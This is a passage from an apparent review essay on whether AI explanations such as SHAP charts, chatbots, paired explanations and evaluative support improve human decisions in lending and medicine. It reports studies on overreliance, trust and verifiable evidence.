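Their result is also compatible with a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which Marusich and colleagues cite as showing that explanations often do not improve decisions beyond what the AI's prediction achieves alone. People given a prediction and an explanation may decide better than people given neither simply because the prediction is good. Schemmer and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to a bank that already displays a score, since the bank is deciding only whether to add an explanation.

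Explanations do help in some tasks, and *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests why by re-analysing two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether texts were deceptive, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether texts were positive or negative, and explanations made little difference because they added little to what people had already taken into account. An explanation that only repeats what a loan officer would have thought anyway is likely to fail for the same reason. A designer can avoid this by using the officer's concepts to convey a fact the officer does not know, such as that the applicant's debts are twice the figure on the form.

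### Liking an explanation and deciding well

People's ratings of an explanation are poor evidence of its effect on their decisions. In He and colleagues' experiment, people who felt the explanations had helped them understand the important facts were no more accurate than others (a correlation of 0.05) and were less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong (−0.29). People who trusted the AI more also kept fewer right answers.

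He and colleagues also measured understanding objectively, by comparing the three facts each person considered most important with the model's SHAP ranking. This score did correlate with accuracy (0.33), but people with higher scores also kept fewer right answers (−0.30). Someone who adopts the model's priorities would tend to share its mistakes.

Two studies of doctors cited in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) show why the same distinction matters in medicine. In one, 63 surgeons and physicians rated explanations written for clinicians higher on acceptance, trust and usability than raw SHAP charts. Those ratings, like the ones for MIND-X, do not measure whether the explanations led to better decisions. In the other, the trust that 223 dermatologists reported accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on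 the AI. Trust therefore influences reliance, but knowing how much doctors trust a system is not enough to predict well when they will follow it.

Reinhard, Li and colleagues reviewed 107 experiments in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) and concluded that research still lacks a clear account of how explanations, people's perceptions and real outcomes are connected. They recommend tracing each step separately, from the explanation to what people think of it, to what they then do, and to the outcome.

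### Limiting the wording to what the model used

One way to make an explanation readable without inventing reasons is to stop a language model from writing freely about results. Barbu and colleagues built an assistant this way for a program that predicts heart disease. The language model interprets the user's question and chooses an analysis, such as a SHAP calculation. Other software runs the analysis and presents the result in a fixed template, so the language model never receives the result and cannot misreport it.

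Five people with backgrounds in healthcare tried both the assistant and a dashboard. They found advantages in each, and all three who gave interviews wanted the two combined. The trial did not compare the assistant with an unrestricted version, so it cannot show whether the restriction prevents misunderstandings. Fixed templates also limit how far a designer can adapt an explanation to its reader.

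A faithful explanation can support a wrong decision. In the opening example, the late payments did lower the applicant's score, so the explanation would pass a check against the model's computation even though the payments belonged to someone else.

### Pairing explanations that correct each other

Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose pairing explanations so that each corrects a likely misreading of the other. In their example, a feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most to a patient's predicted heart attack risk. The patient might conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual shows that a smaller change in blood pressure together with more exercise would alter the prediction. On its own, the counterfactual might suggest that blood pressure and exercise contributed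 most, a misreading that the attribution corrects.

The two explanations should overlap enough for people to connect them, but not so much that one repeats the other. The researchers express the new information that explanation Y adds to explanation X as

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

where H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in Y and I(X; Y) is the amount the two share. Maximising this number would favour pairs with nothing in common, so designers also have to keep some overlap.

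The paper did not test these pairs on users. The closest evidence comes from the later credit card experiment, in which a chatbot that supplemented a SHAP chart helped people recognise which questions the chart could not answer. That is different from recognising a wrong recommendation. The chatbots tested by He and colleagues required users to view at least two kinds of explanation, and overreliance still increased. Both explanations in a pair also describe the same model, so neither will necessarily show when the model is wrong about the patient.

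### Showing evidence for and against

He and colleagues also tried "evaluative" support, in which an AI offers evidence for and against a person's own decision. Their chatbot asked users which three facts had mattered most to them, then encouraged them to compare those with the facts that had influenced the model. This chatbot did no better than the ordinary scripted one on trust, accuracy or appropriate reliance.

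This is a limited test of the approach, because users still saw the AI's recommendation and the chatbot mostly compared reasons. A stronger test would withhold the recommendation, give the officer the best evidence for approving and for refusing the loan, and measure how often the officer made the right decision.

### Giving users something to check

The red message about bedrooms and bathrooms was the most successful remedy in these experiments. It pointed people to a fact about the apartment that they could check at a glance, without understanding the model. But the researchers knew in advance which apartments were unusual. In practice, software would have to identify the unusual cases, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest, and it would miss some that look ordinary.

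Other attempts to make people think before accepting advice have had mixed results. Yao revealed the SHAP highlighting in stages and, for some participants, added a "boundary cue" that changed how the screen framed it. People who saw the cue agreed with fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations and possibly fewer of its right ones, but the statistical evidence for these differences was weak. Yao also cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which interfaces that made people think harder reduced overreliance, but people rated them less favourably. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice isn't enough to prevent overreliance, since He and colleagues did that with every group and still found it.

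A designer can make a claim easier to check by showing the evidence beside it. The bank could show the dates, the account number and the account holder's address next to "mainly because of late payments". An officer who compared the address with the one on the application could then discover that the payments belonged to another customer.
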